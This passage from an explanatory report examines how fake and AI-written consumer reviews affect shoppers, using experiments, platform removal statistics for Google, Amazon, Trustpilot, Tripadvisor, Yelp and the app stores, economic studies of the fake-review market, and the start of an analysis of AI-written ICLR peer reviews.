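| What shoppers saw for the "Don't Buy" product | Chose "Don't Buy" | Chose "Best Buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine stars and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Stars inflated to 4.8 | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% |
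| Inflated stars and blatantly fake written reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated stars, fake written reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Inflated star ratings and fake review text together more than doubled the share of people who picked the worst product, and the text accounted for over half of the increase. Blatant fakes, which included praise for a face cream and comments from reviewers who admitted that the seller had offered them money, worked almost as well as plausible ones. The fake reviews were slightly edited versions of real Amazon reviews from before ChatGPT, so the experiment didn't test AI writing. But if text this clumsy can mislead shoppers, an LLM's better prose may add little persuasive power, and LLMs would mainly help manipulators post more reviews and get them past moderators.

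To measure how much the bad choices cost shoppers, Akesson and colleagues showed another 1,000 people the Which? test scores and asked the most they would pay for each product. A computer then drew a random price, and participants chosen by lottery bought the product if that price was below their figure. This rule rewards honest answers, because a higher answer risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good deal. On average, people would pay £25.78 for the "Best Buy" headphones and £6.49 for the "Don't Buy" pair, so a shopper whom fake reviews moved from the first to the second lost about £19. The average loss among everyone who saw inflated stars and fake text, including those whose choice didn't change, was 12 cents per dollar spent.

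The warning, a banner with advice on spotting fakes, undid about 44% of the harm in the group that saw it. It moved people from the worst product to the mediocre ones but didn't raise sales of the best. Frequent Amazon users were more easily misled than occasional ones, so experience doesn't seem to protect people.

The 12-cent loss applies when one product in five has fake reviews and that product is the worst. Participants also had to choose a product, whereas real shoppers can leave without buying. Estimating the loss across a whole site would require knowing how often shoppers encounter such a product, and researchers can't learn that from an experiment in which they plant the fakes themselves.

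A single shopping session also can't show what happens as people learn to distrust reviews. In Akesson's experiment, shoppers who already distrusted them lost 8 cents per dollar to the fakes, compared with 13 cents for other shoppers. But Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) point out in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of Amazon, that distrust also does harm, because shoppers who discount every good rating pass over products that deserve one.

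## What review sites and app stores report removing

Review platforms, unlike outside researchers, see every submission and the account behind it. Most large platforms publish a yearly count of the reviews they blocked or removed, and most of these counts have risen since LLMs made reviews easier to write. The rise is weak evidence of an increase in AI-written reviews, because platforms remove reviews for many reasons and seldom publish how many of the removed reviews were written by an LLM.

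### Removals by platform and year

The figures below come from the companies, in some cases through press reports. Many announcements omit the number of submissions, so several cells are blank. Apple and Google Play count star ratings together with written reviews.

| Platform | Year | Submitted | Blocked or removed | Share | Suspected AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2020 | | 55 million | | |
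| | 2021 | | 95 million | | |
| | 2022 | | 115 million | | |
| | 2023 | | 170 million | | |
| | 2024 | | 240 million | | |
| | 2025 | about 1.3 billion | 292 million | about 23% | |
| Amazon | 2023 | | over 250 million | | |
| | 2024 | | over 275 million | | |
| | 2025 | | "hundreds of millions" | | |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% | |
| | 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | |
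| Tripadvisor | 2022 | | 1.2 million | | |
| | 2023 | 31 million | 2 million | 6.3% | |
| | 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | 8.7% | 214,000 |
| Yelp | 2024 | 21 million | about 630,000 | 3% | |
| | 2025 | 22 million | about 2.4 million | 11% | nearly 500,000 |
| Apple App Store | 2022 | over 1 billion | 147 million | under 15% | |
| | 2023 | | 152 million | | |
| | 2024 | 1.2 billion | 143 million | 12% | |
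| | 2025 | 1.3 billion | 195 million | 15% | |
| Google Play | 2025 | | 160 million | | |

Some of these entries are estimates. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than 1 billion, so the share blocked or removed was roughly 23% (292 ÷ 1,292). Yelp publishes percentages and a rounded total, so its removal counts are the percentages multiplied by that total.

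Amazon reports how many suspected fake reviews it blocks, but not how many reviews are submitted in total. Amazon (2024) reported blocking over 250 million in 2023, and the company later reported over 275 million for 2024. For 2025, Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions", which could be a rise or a fall from 2024.

The shares are a poor guide to which platform has the most fraud, because the companies count different things. Google counts every review that breaks its rules. Its *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, which covers 2020, includes pranks and profanity among the abuses it describes. Tripadvisor counts reviews by people trying to manipulate a business's reputation, in which it includes some real guests who posted in return for a discount. Yelp removed 11% of its 2025 reviews, and its software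 classed another 17% as "not recommended", so its share is 11% counting only deletions or 28% counting everything the company held back.

### More fraud or better detection

A rise in removals can mean that people are posting more fake reviews or that the platform is catching more of them. Suppose people submit 10 million fakes every year and a platform catches half. It removes 5 million and leaves 5 million online. If it then learns to catch three-quarters, removals rise by half, to 7.5 million, while the number of fakes shoppers can see falls by half, to 2.5 million.

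Google Maps has the longest series, and removals there rose more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025. But 2020 was an unusual year. Google removed 20 million fewer reviews than in 2019, and it attributes the drop to people going out less during the pandemic and writing fewer reviews. Whether removals sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 depends on the starting year:

- From 75 million in 2019, removals grew by an average of 15% a year until 2022, and by 36% a year from then until 2025.
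- From 55 million in 2020, they grew by 45% a year until 2022, and then slowed to the same 36%.

Google credits its own software for much of the increase. Gupta (2023), in *New ways we tackle fake contributions on Google Maps*, attributes a rise of over 20% in 2022 to updated machine-learning models. Google's *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful* gives a similar reason for a rise of over 45% in 2023. Leader (2025), in *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, writes that in 2024 Google could recheck reviews more often and find new patterns of abuse months after the reviews were posted. Google has an interest in explaining the numbers this way, but the explanation is plausible because software finds nearly everything that Google removes, so a change in the software can change the total. Google's *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021* reports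 that the company took down just over 1 million reviews that people had reported to it directly, about 1% of the 95 million removed that year.

One large operation can also raise the count. In 2023 Google caught over five million attempted fake reviews from a single scam within a few weeks, or about 3% of the year's removals.

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews in 2025, up 73% from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Growth in the site explains only a small part of the increase. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* gives a total of 61 million reviews for 2024, of which Trustpilot removed 7.4%. At that rate, it would have removed 5.2 million of the 70 million reviews in 2025. The other 2.6 million removals must come from more fraud, stricter rules, better detection or some mixture. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors"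 are using AI to scale up their deception, but its total doesn't separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones.

Tripadvisor's figures suggest more clearly that removals rose because of detection and policy. PhocusWire reports that removals of fraudulent reviews rose from 2 million in 2023 to 2.7 million in 2024, while attempts to post fakes fell by 34%. Total submissions hardly changed from the 31 million that Hospitality Today's *Tripadvisor blocks 2 million fake reviews in 2023* gives for 2023. If attempts fell, Tripadvisor must have caught a larger share of the fakes or begun to count more kinds of review as fake. But the 34% figure is somewhat uncertain, because a platform can only estimate how many attempts it missed.

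In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, says the company both improved its detection and took a harder line on rewards for reviews. Some businesses reward employees who are named in reviews, and those employees then ask relatives and friends to post one. Tripadvisor (2025) linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to such programs, a number about half the size of the increase over 2023. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those it would have removed under its earlier policy.

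### The airline phone scam in Yelp's figures

The share of reviews Yelp removed rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, when its systems also filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews. Those reviews may not explain the rise, because Yelp's report for 2025 also describes a surge in accounts that took part in airline phone-support scams. The fraudsters behind these scams don't care what rating a business ends up with. They post a false customer-service number so that travelers trying to reach an airline call them instead.

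Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, of which more than 889,800 belonged to such scams. When it closes an account for deceptive behavior it also removes the account's reviews, and the 11% includes those removals. The number of reviews removed each year was roughly:

- 2024: 21 million × 3% = 630,000
- 2025: 22 million × 11% = 2,420,000

The increase was therefore about 1.79 million. If each scam account had posted two reviews, the scam would account for 1.78 million removals, nearly the entire increase.

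The scam had begun before 2025, and Yelp's report for 2024 attributes most of that year's 551,200 account closures to it. If 400,000 of those were scam accounts, the number of scam accounts rose by about 490,000 in 2025, and each additional account would need to have posted an average of 3.7 reviews to explain the whole increase. Yelp doesn't publish the number of reviews per scam account. An average of 3.7 is less likely than two, but the scam could still explain a large part of the increase.

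Suspected AI-written reviews could explain at most 28% of the increase, and only if Yelp deleted all 500,000 of them in 2025 and none the year before. The real share is probably smaller, because Yelp had already adjusted its software in 2024 to stop recommending reviews that AI might have written, and "filtered out" may mean that Yelp classed many of the 2025 reviews as "not recommended" without deleting them. The explanations can also overlap, since a scammer may use an LLM to write the posts that carry the false phone number.

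Few of Yelp's account closures involve the trade in fake reviews. Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts for belonging to review-exchange rings or other suspicious review activity, a 49% rise that it attributes to its own audit. It also removed over 80,000 reviews in the United States that were posted after businesses attracted public attention, often through a viral post. Many people who post such reviews write sincerely and in their own words, but have never been customers.

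### Honest customers among the AI-written reviews

Only two of the seven services in the table, Tripadvisor and Yelp, have a figure for suspected AI-written reviews. Tripadvisor's 214,000 were 0.7% of its submissions in 2024, and Yelp's nearly 500,000 were 2.3% of its submissions in 2025. Both companies ban AI-written reviews even from real customers, so these counts can include real customers' reviews as well as fake ones.

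Foley says that most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor come from ordinary travelers who wanted their writing to look more polished, and are not fake. Tripadvisor still removes them to keep its pages from becoming a "sea of sameness."

Tripadvisor can compare a suspicious text with the behavior of the account that posted it, so Foley is better placed than an outside researcher to make this judgment. But Foley gives no percentage and doesn't say how the company established that the travelers were real. If "most" means at least half, no more than 107,000 of the reviews Tripadvisor removed as AI-written were fake. That is equivalent to 4% of the 2.7 million fraudulent reviews it caught in the same year.

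The true number of AI-written fakes could still be much higher. Foley says Tripadvisor's system relies less and less on a review's text and more on how someone posted it. If the posting pattern shows that a review is fake, the company doesn't need to find out whether an LLM wrote it, so some of the other fraudulent reviews may be AI-written too. Careful forgers' reviews are also less likely to be among the 214,000 than honest travelers' reviews, because honest travelers have no reason to hide that they used a chatbot.

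The kinds of fraud that Tripadvisor finds suggest that writing was seldom the main obstacle to posting fake reviews. Owners, employees and others connected to a business posted 54% of the fakes, aiming to raise its rating. Independent members who broke the fraud rules posted another 39%. Professional sellers, who would save the most on writing because they produce reviews in bulk, posted few. PhocusWire reports that paid reviews made up 2.1% of the total and vandalism 4.8%, while NBC DFW reports 4.8% for paid reviews. On either figure, Tripadvisor caught fewer than 130,000 paid reviews in the year. Amazon, by contrast, blames its fake reviews mainly on brokers, who offer customers money or free products for posting.

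### Star ratings and blocked accounts in app stores

App store figures are an even less direct guide to AI writing, because many of the items removed are ratings with no text. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company blocked close to 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025, but does not give separate figures for each. Google also gives only a combined figure for Google Play, which blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews that year.

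A short calculation shows how far an attacker can get with stars alone. Google says that it prevented an average drop of half a star for apps that suffered review bombing, in which many people give an app low ratings at once. Suppose an app has 1,000 ratings that average 4.5. To bring it down to 4.0, attackers need only 167 one-star ratings:

(1,000 × 4.5 + 167 × 1) ÷ 1,167 = 4.0

Each rating needs an account, so app stores put much of their effort into stopping fraudulent sign-ups. Apple rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create fraudulent customer accounts in 2025, up from 711 million in 2024, according to Neowin's *Apple says it saved users from losing $9 billion in fraudulent transactions*. The 2025 figure is higher than the App Store's 850 million weekly visitors, so automated programs probably made most of the attempts. Such accounts are also used to spam users and manipulate the charts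 of popular apps.

Blocked sign-ups also distort the count of fake reviews. An account that Apple rejects at sign-up can't post reviews, so the fakes it would have posted aren't among the 195 million. Better screening could therefore reduce the number of removed reviews even if fraudsters tried just as hard. Apple deactivated 40.4 million customer accounts in 2025, down from about 129 million in 2024. The drop may have occurred because Apple began to block more accounts at sign-up, although the company doesn't give this as the reason.

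Apple's earlier figures show no steady rise after ChatGPT appeared. Apple blocked or removed 147 million ratings and reviews in 2022, and TweakTown's *Apple's App Store stopped more than $7 billion in fraudulent transactions* gives a figure of nearly 152 million for 2023. Apple (2025) reported 143 million for 2024, before the jump to 195 million in 2025. Apple described the 2022 items as failing its moderation standards and the 2024 items as fraudulent, so the years may not be strictly comparable. If removals had grown only as fast as the number of ratings, they would have reached about 155 million in 2025. The other 40 million could reflect more fraud or the AI tools Apple now uses to find it.

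These figures can't settle a developer's claim that a store deleted genuine reviews. Apple calls all 195 million ratings and reviews it blocked fraudulent and gives no error rate. If 2% were genuine, it would have blocked nearly 4 million honest ones. With review bombing, a store may likewise struggle to distinguish an organized attack from many real users who dislike the same update.

### Missed fakes and lost genuine reviews

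Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated detection accounted for 91% of Trustpilot's removals in 2025. This figure doesn't measure the share of fakes that Trustpilot catches, because removal counts exclude the fakes a platform missed. Trustpilot could find only one fake in ten and still report the same percentage.

If all 7.8 million removals were correct and made up 90% of the fakes submitted, about 870,000 fakes remained among the 62 million reviews that Trustpilot kept, or 1.4%. If they made up only half, 7.8 million fakes remained, or about 13%. The published removal total would be the same in both cases, although the difference would matter a great deal to shoppers.

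Outsiders can sometimes find what a platform missed. In its investigation of fake-review brokers, Which? found a business with a Trustpilot alert for misleading behavior and a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. Reviewers who had rated no other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. One-time reviewers are common on Trustpilot, where more than 23 million people posted their first review in 2025, but 91% is still suspicious. Trustpilot had evidently noticed the business but left most of its rating intact. Osborne attributes part of the problem to the methods fake-review sellers have developed to evade platforms. A single case like this can't establish how many fake reviews remain on a site.

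In 2021 Google estimated that the fraudulent or abusive material remaining on Maps made up less than 1% of all content that people viewed there. The estimate covers photos and business details as well as reviews. It is based on views, so a fake on a page that few people visit hardly affects it. Google didn't explain how it identified abuse that its systems had failed to remove.

The best outside count of disappearing reviews comes from Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company followed 4.9 million Google reviews on 9,048 business profiles in the United States and Europe. Reviewflowz randomly chose businesses that were not its clients and collected every review each morning for two weeks in August 2026. Of the 25,895 new reviews it tracked, 1.95% disappeared within seven days.

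This is much lower than the 23% that Google's own figures imply, but the numbers are compatible. Google blocks most of the offending reviews before anyone sees them, and Reviewflowz could count only published ones. It also missed any review that appeared and disappeared between two of its morning visits.

One-star reviews, reviews by first-time posters and reviews on near-perfect profiles were the most likely to disappear. Fakes often fit this description, but so does an honest complaint from someone who opened an account after a single bad experience. A count of disappearances doesn't show which reviews were fake, or whether Google removed them or the reviewers changed their minds. Four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms accounted for about a third of the 4,590 disappearances that Reviewflowz recorded, so it left them out of most of its averages.

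The European Union's Digital Services Act should make such errors easier to see. It requires online platforms, except small firms, to publish regular reports on their content moderation. The reports must give the number of decisions reversed after complaints and include indicators of how accurate the automated systems are. The companies' yearly announcements about fake reviews generally omit these numbers. But one error rate for all of a platform's moderation would reveal little about reviews, because it could also cover counterfeit goods and hate speech.

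For now, the companies mostly assess their own performance, and they have commercial reasons to publish large numbers. In an announcement of new marketing features, Trustpilot cited its 7.8 million removals as evidence that its reviews are valuable to AI search tools. Regulators don't always accept such assurances. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, a decision the company disputes.

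### How large AI's share could be

Even the direct counts of suspected AI text depend on the errors of the detectors behind them. Let a be the true share of AI-written reviews, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of reviews that the platform flags is then:

a × d + (1 − a) × f

Yelp flagged about 2.3% of its 2025 reviews but doesn't publish its detection rate (d) or false positive rate (f), so the true share of AI-written reviews could be much lower or higher. If its system performed as Pangram did on short Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test, with a detection rate of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 1.9%, the true share would be 0.4%, and more than four-fifths of the flagged reviews would be human-written. If the system instead never flagged human writing but caught one in five AI-written reviews, the true share would be about 11%.

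Neither percentage is a share of fake reviews, and the table doesn't give the number of reviews that were both fake and AI-written. Without that number, the figures can't establish whether AI accounts for a small part of review fraud or most of it.

Removal figures show that fraud and other abuse were already widespread before AI text became easy to produce. In 2022, Google removed 115 million reviews from Maps, and Apple blocked or removed 147 million ratings and reviews from the App Store. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

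## Studies of consumer reviews before and after cheap AI text

Years before ChatGPT, economists had measured who bought fake reviews and what the reviews cost. The largest study since then examined Trustpilot and found that unverified reviews turned slightly more negative in the week after OpenAI released a new model. The study's proposed explanation is that firms were using AI to attack competitors, but other explanations fit the data about as well.

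### Who bought fake reviews before LLMs

In *Fake It till you make it* (2016), Luca and Zervas studied fake restaurant reviews on Yelp. They had no direct record of cheating, so they counted the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered as suspicious, roughly 16% of all restaurant reviews. By this measure, restaurants with weak reputations, meaning few reviews or recent bad ones, were more likely to commit fraud. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews, which suggests that some owners were attacking their rivals.

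The weak point is Yelp's filter, which may have been biased. If it was more likely to flag first-time reviewers, for example, any restaurant that attracted them would have appeared to have fake reviews. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and the main results held.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed the buying of fake reviews. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020 there were about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 new requests per group per day. Adding the groups together counts some people more than once, because sellers and reviewers joined several groups. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but they quickly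 came back.

A seller would post a photo of the product and ask for reviews. The reviewer searched for the product by keyword, since a direct link might have alerted Amazon, and bought it. They then posted a five-star review, ideally after waiting ten days, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted Americans with a history of reviews, and encouraged long, detailed text with photos.

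Research assistants identified about 1,500 of these products between October 2019 and June 2020. Few were new or badly rated. The median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products. Some of those ratings may have come from earlier campaigns the researchers didn't see.

Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. But many sellers also cut prices and advertised more during this period. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited just before or during the purge got little or no boost from recruiting. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary by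 the same three economists, compares them with sellers who recruited at other times and puts the effect at about 16% of sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by sales.

The gains faded in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. The average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, and sales declined. The rise in one-star reviews was steepest for young products, whose sellers had the best justification for buying a first few reviews. This is evidence against the possibility, allowed by Dellarocas's model, that sellers were buying reviews to get good products noticed, because later customers should have liked those products.

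Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the campaign had usually ended. The reviews it deleted were longer than those it kept, and 98% of the deleted reviews came from verified purchases.

### What a fake Amazon review cost

He and colleagues also worked out what a seller pays. The seller refunds the price and sales tax, pays PayPal's fee, and loses the product and Amazon's cut of the sale, but gets the rest of the price back from Amazon. Without a cash commission, the cost of one review is:

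production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's cut)

They put the tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and Amazon's cut at 8% in the cheaper categories. The table applies the formula to their example of two products that both sell for $25.

| | Lower-quality product | Higher-quality product |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
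| Profit on one genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Genuine sales needed to recover the cost | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The seller of the worse product has more reason to cheat, because that product costs less to give away and earns more on each sale. The figures do not include the risk of punishment.

Almost none of this cost is for writing, so an LLM would save the seller little. A seller of the $15 product who added the average commission would pay $25.61. Even if AI made commissions unnecessary, three-quarters of that cost would remain.

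The cost of verified reviews also discourages sellers from attacking rivals. A seller who wanted a verified one-star review of a competitor's $25 product would have to refund the full price, tax and fee, about $27, and would get nothing back from Amazon. The benefit would also be spread over every other product in the category. Sellers avoid this expense on sites that accept reviews without a purchase. *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* (Foran, 2026) reports on overseas review rings that sell negative reviews of competitors as well as praise.

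Sellers still recruit people to write reviews, even though AI can now produce the text. In October 2026, Osborne described sellers on Facebook offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews, as well as specialized websites that coordinate "individuals or bots".

### Trustpilot reviews after OpenAI releases

If cheap AI text has changed reviewing, reviews should change when AI text becomes cheaper or better. Lerman and colleagues looked for such a change in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. They listed ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices for developers, released a cheaper or more efficient model, or did both. They then compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after, using 2.8 million reviews in total.

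Lerman and colleagues compared verified and unverified Trustpilot reviews rather than trying to identify AI-written text. About 60% of Trustpilot's reviews are verified, meaning linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. Unverified reviews are easier to fake, so the researchers assumed that changes in AI would affect them more.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one-star reviews become more common in both groups after a release:

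| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified reviews | 40.0% | 41.0% | +1.0 point |
| Verified reviews | 14.0% | 14.6% | +0.6 points |

Something unrelated to AI, such as a postal strike, may have annoyed both kinds of customers. The verified reviews show how much the share would have risen anyway, so the estimated effect of the release is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the release. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the gap between the groups was steady before the release. In the Trustpilot data, the gap was steady for star ratings but not for the number of reviews.

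The regressions also compare each company with itself and control for the calendar week. The table gives the estimated change in unverified reviews relative to verified ones. Results in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column covers bursts, defined as days when one company received 20 to 99 reviews of the same type.

| Events | Dates | Average rating, stars | One-star share, points | Five-star share, points | Chance of a burst, points |
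|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 | (+0.004) |
| New model only | 4 | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 | +0.011 |
| Price cut only | 4 | (−0.005) | (−0.02) | (−0.16) | (−0.005) |
| Both | 2 | (−0.011) | (+0.20) | (−0.34) | (+0.004) |

These are small effects. If the one-star estimate applied evenly, it would amount to about 1,900 reviews over the ten weeks that followed the events:

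2.8 million × 40% unverified × ½ posted after the event × 0.34% ≈ 1,900

Lerman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity, because it covers only immediate responses and only reviews that Trustpilot had not removed. That is right if AI-written reviews caused the change, but whether they did is in doubt.

New models mattered more than price cuts, which is plausible. In January 2024 OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-3.5 Turbo from $2.00 to $1.50 per million tokens, which would have saved a forger ten cents on a thousand 200-token reviews. That saving is too small to change a forger's plans, whereas a better model might get more reviews past a moderator. The distinction is somewhat blurred, however, because Lerman and colleagues class March 1, 2023 as a price cut, but OpenAI also first let developers build on ChatGPT's model that day.

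### Were businesses attacking their rivals?

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used the new language models to post one-star reviews of competitors. Such attacks are harder to trace than fake praise, because the victim may have dozens of rivals, while a firm that receives fake praise is an obvious suspect. Negative reviews also tend to influence buyers more than positive ones, and better models help more with complaints because a convincing complaint needs more detail than praise does. Brokers sell such attacks, and Luca and Zervas found signs of them on Yelp long before LLMs.

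But the share of one-star reviews can rise even if their number doesn't. The next table starts with 1,000 reviews, divided according to the study's average shares before the events, which cover verified and unverified reviews together.

| | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 26.4% | 62.8% |
| After adding 5 one-star reviews | 26.8% | 62.5% |
| After losing 13 five-star reviews | 26.7% | 62.3% |
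| Estimated by Lerman and colleagues | 26.7% | 62.3% |

A loss of five-star reviews fits the data slightly better than an increase in one-star reviews, but the difference is within the margin of error. The number of unverified one-star reviews did not rise relative to verified ones, but the two groups' counts were already diverging before the events, so this comparison can't settle the question either.

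The dataset contains only reviews that survived moderation, so five-star reviews could be missing because Trustpilot removed them. Suppose some firms had been buying human-written praise that got through, then switched to AI-written praise after a model release. If Trustpilot's software caught more of the AI-written fakes than of the human-written ones, fewer five-star reviews would remain, and the published reviews would turn more negative even though firms were using AI to promote themselves.

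Lerman and colleagues think a change in filtering is a less likely explanation, because the effect was brief and appeared mainly at companies with the fewest and the most reviews, whereas a general change in moderation should have affected all companies. This reasoning works fairly well against the possibility that Trustpilot happened to tighten its rules ten times, but less well if Trustpilot was removing reviews in response to what particular firms had posted. They accept that they can't rule out an interaction of that kind.

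The results by company size don't clearly favor attacks. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the five-star share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the quarter of companies with the fewest reviews and by 0.8 points in the quarter with the most. An attack would produce more one-star reviews, but neither group had a statistically significant rise in them. It is reasonable to explain the pattern by saying that small firms are easy to damage and large ones are worth damaging, but a larger drop among mid-sized firms would have been just as easy to explain.

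Angry customers are another possible source. Unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified ones even before the events, perhaps partly because companies invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while unhappy customers post without an invitation. Someone with a grievance might finally write it up when ChatGPT improves. OpenAI put GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini into ChatGPT as well as selling them to developers, so customers and forgers got the better models at the same time. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't pay developer prices, so they would respond to new models but not to price cuts, which matches the pattern in the data.

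The fall in ratings was largest three to five days after the event and then faded. It is less clear why customers would respond within days and then stop. Attacks by competitors don't easily explain this timing either, since a firm with a better tool for posting fake reviews has no reason to give it up after a week. Perhaps Trustpilot got better at detecting the fakes, or the forgers worked in short campaigns.

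The text of the reviews provides little evidence about whether AI wrote any of them. Lerman and colleagues expected AI writing to make a company's reviews more alike, but neither similarity nor length changed measurably. Fewer than one review in a hundred was affected, so the averages would hardly move even if AI had written all of those.

Separate estimates for the four dates that had only a new model release show how much the results depend on a few weeks. Both columns are in percentage points.

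| Release | One-star share | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | +0.99 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | −0.04 | −0.005 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | +1.03 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini realtime, December 2024 | +1.11 | +0.032 |

GPT-4o mini was the cheapest way to write reviews in bulk, but the share of one-star reviews did not rise on average after its release. The largest estimate is for the release of a model built for live conversation, and it is not statistically significant by itself. However, the three largest one-star estimates among all ten dates fall on these four releases. That would happen about one time in 30 if the type of event made no difference, so the pattern is probably more than noise.

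The evidence on bursts is much weaker. The December date accounts for more than three-quarters of the average in the last column, and it is the only one of the four dates before which the two groups had moved in parallel. It also falls a week before Christmas, so the comparison is between December 11 to 17 and December 19 to 25. Most days with 20 to 99 reviews consist of verified reviews, and if companies got fewer of those over the holiday, unverified bursts would appear to rise by comparison. Across all four releases, once the regression allowed for the calendar week, bursts became rarer in both groups but fell less among unverified reviews.

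After some OpenAI releases, the mix of unverified Trustpilot reviews that survived moderation became slightly more negative for a few days. Attacks on rivals are a possible explanation, and they are easy on sites that accept unverified reviews, but the data don't show who wrote a review or why.

### AI-written reviews elsewhere, and whether ratings still predict quality

Attempts to identify individual AI-written reviews suggest the opposite. Lerman and colleagues cite work by Gambetti and Han (2023) on restaurant reviews, in which the reviews classed as AI-written tended to have higher ratings than authentic ones. They also came from users with little history on the platform and appeared more often at less-visited businesses. This looks like self-promotion by restaurants that need customers, similar to what Luca and Zervas found in human-written fakes.

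The two results can both be true, since restaurant owners may praise themselves while Trustpilot's clients attack others, or Trustpilot may remove such praise more successfully. The Trustpilot comparison avoids the errors of text classifiers, but it can't be used to estimate the share of reviews written by AI. Tripadvisor's and Yelp's own counts of suspected AI text measure that share more directly, though they also depend on detectors.

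The shift in Trustpilot ratings is far too small to change whether a higher rating means a better business, which is mainly what shoppers need to know. Unverified reviews make up 40% of the total, so a fall of 0.017 stars among them lowers the average of that week's reviews by 0.007 stars. A company's overall score would move even less because it includes years of older reviews.

The Amazon study is more worrying, although it predates ChatGPT. Products whose sellers bought reviews had above-average ratings when the sellers began recruiting reviewers, but He and colleagues conclude from later one-star reviews that most of these products were of low quality. A high rating was therefore a poor guide to their quality, and even then the review text cost sellers almost nothing. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality, since customers who expected a 4.5-star product may rate a mediocre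 one lower than if they had expected little.

Lerman and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the companies were. Trustpilot's ratings became slightly more accurate after each release if the change they found came from unhappy customers who used ChatGPT to describe real problems, and slightly less accurate if it came from competitors. Researchers could tell which happened by comparing ratings with something reviewers can't influence, such as refund rates or the laboratory tests that Which? runs on products.

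## How much peer review is written by AI, and what it does to scores

Now that AI can write a detailed peer review, such a review no longer shows that the reviewer read the manuscript and judged it. A reviewer still has little chance to pose as several people, as someone posting fake restaurant reviews does, because a conference's organizers know who its reviewers are and assign them their papers.

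Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. About four reviewers score each paper, and the authors reply. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision in a "metareview".

### The scan of ICLR 2026

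In November 2025, authors began posting examples of careless reviews they had received from ICLR. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained that a paper had too much empty space, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its preamble.

Pangram Labs then ran its detector on all the reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-written. That is 21% of the 75,800 reviews cited in a *Nature* headline that Ben's Bites reprinted. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, from light editing upward.

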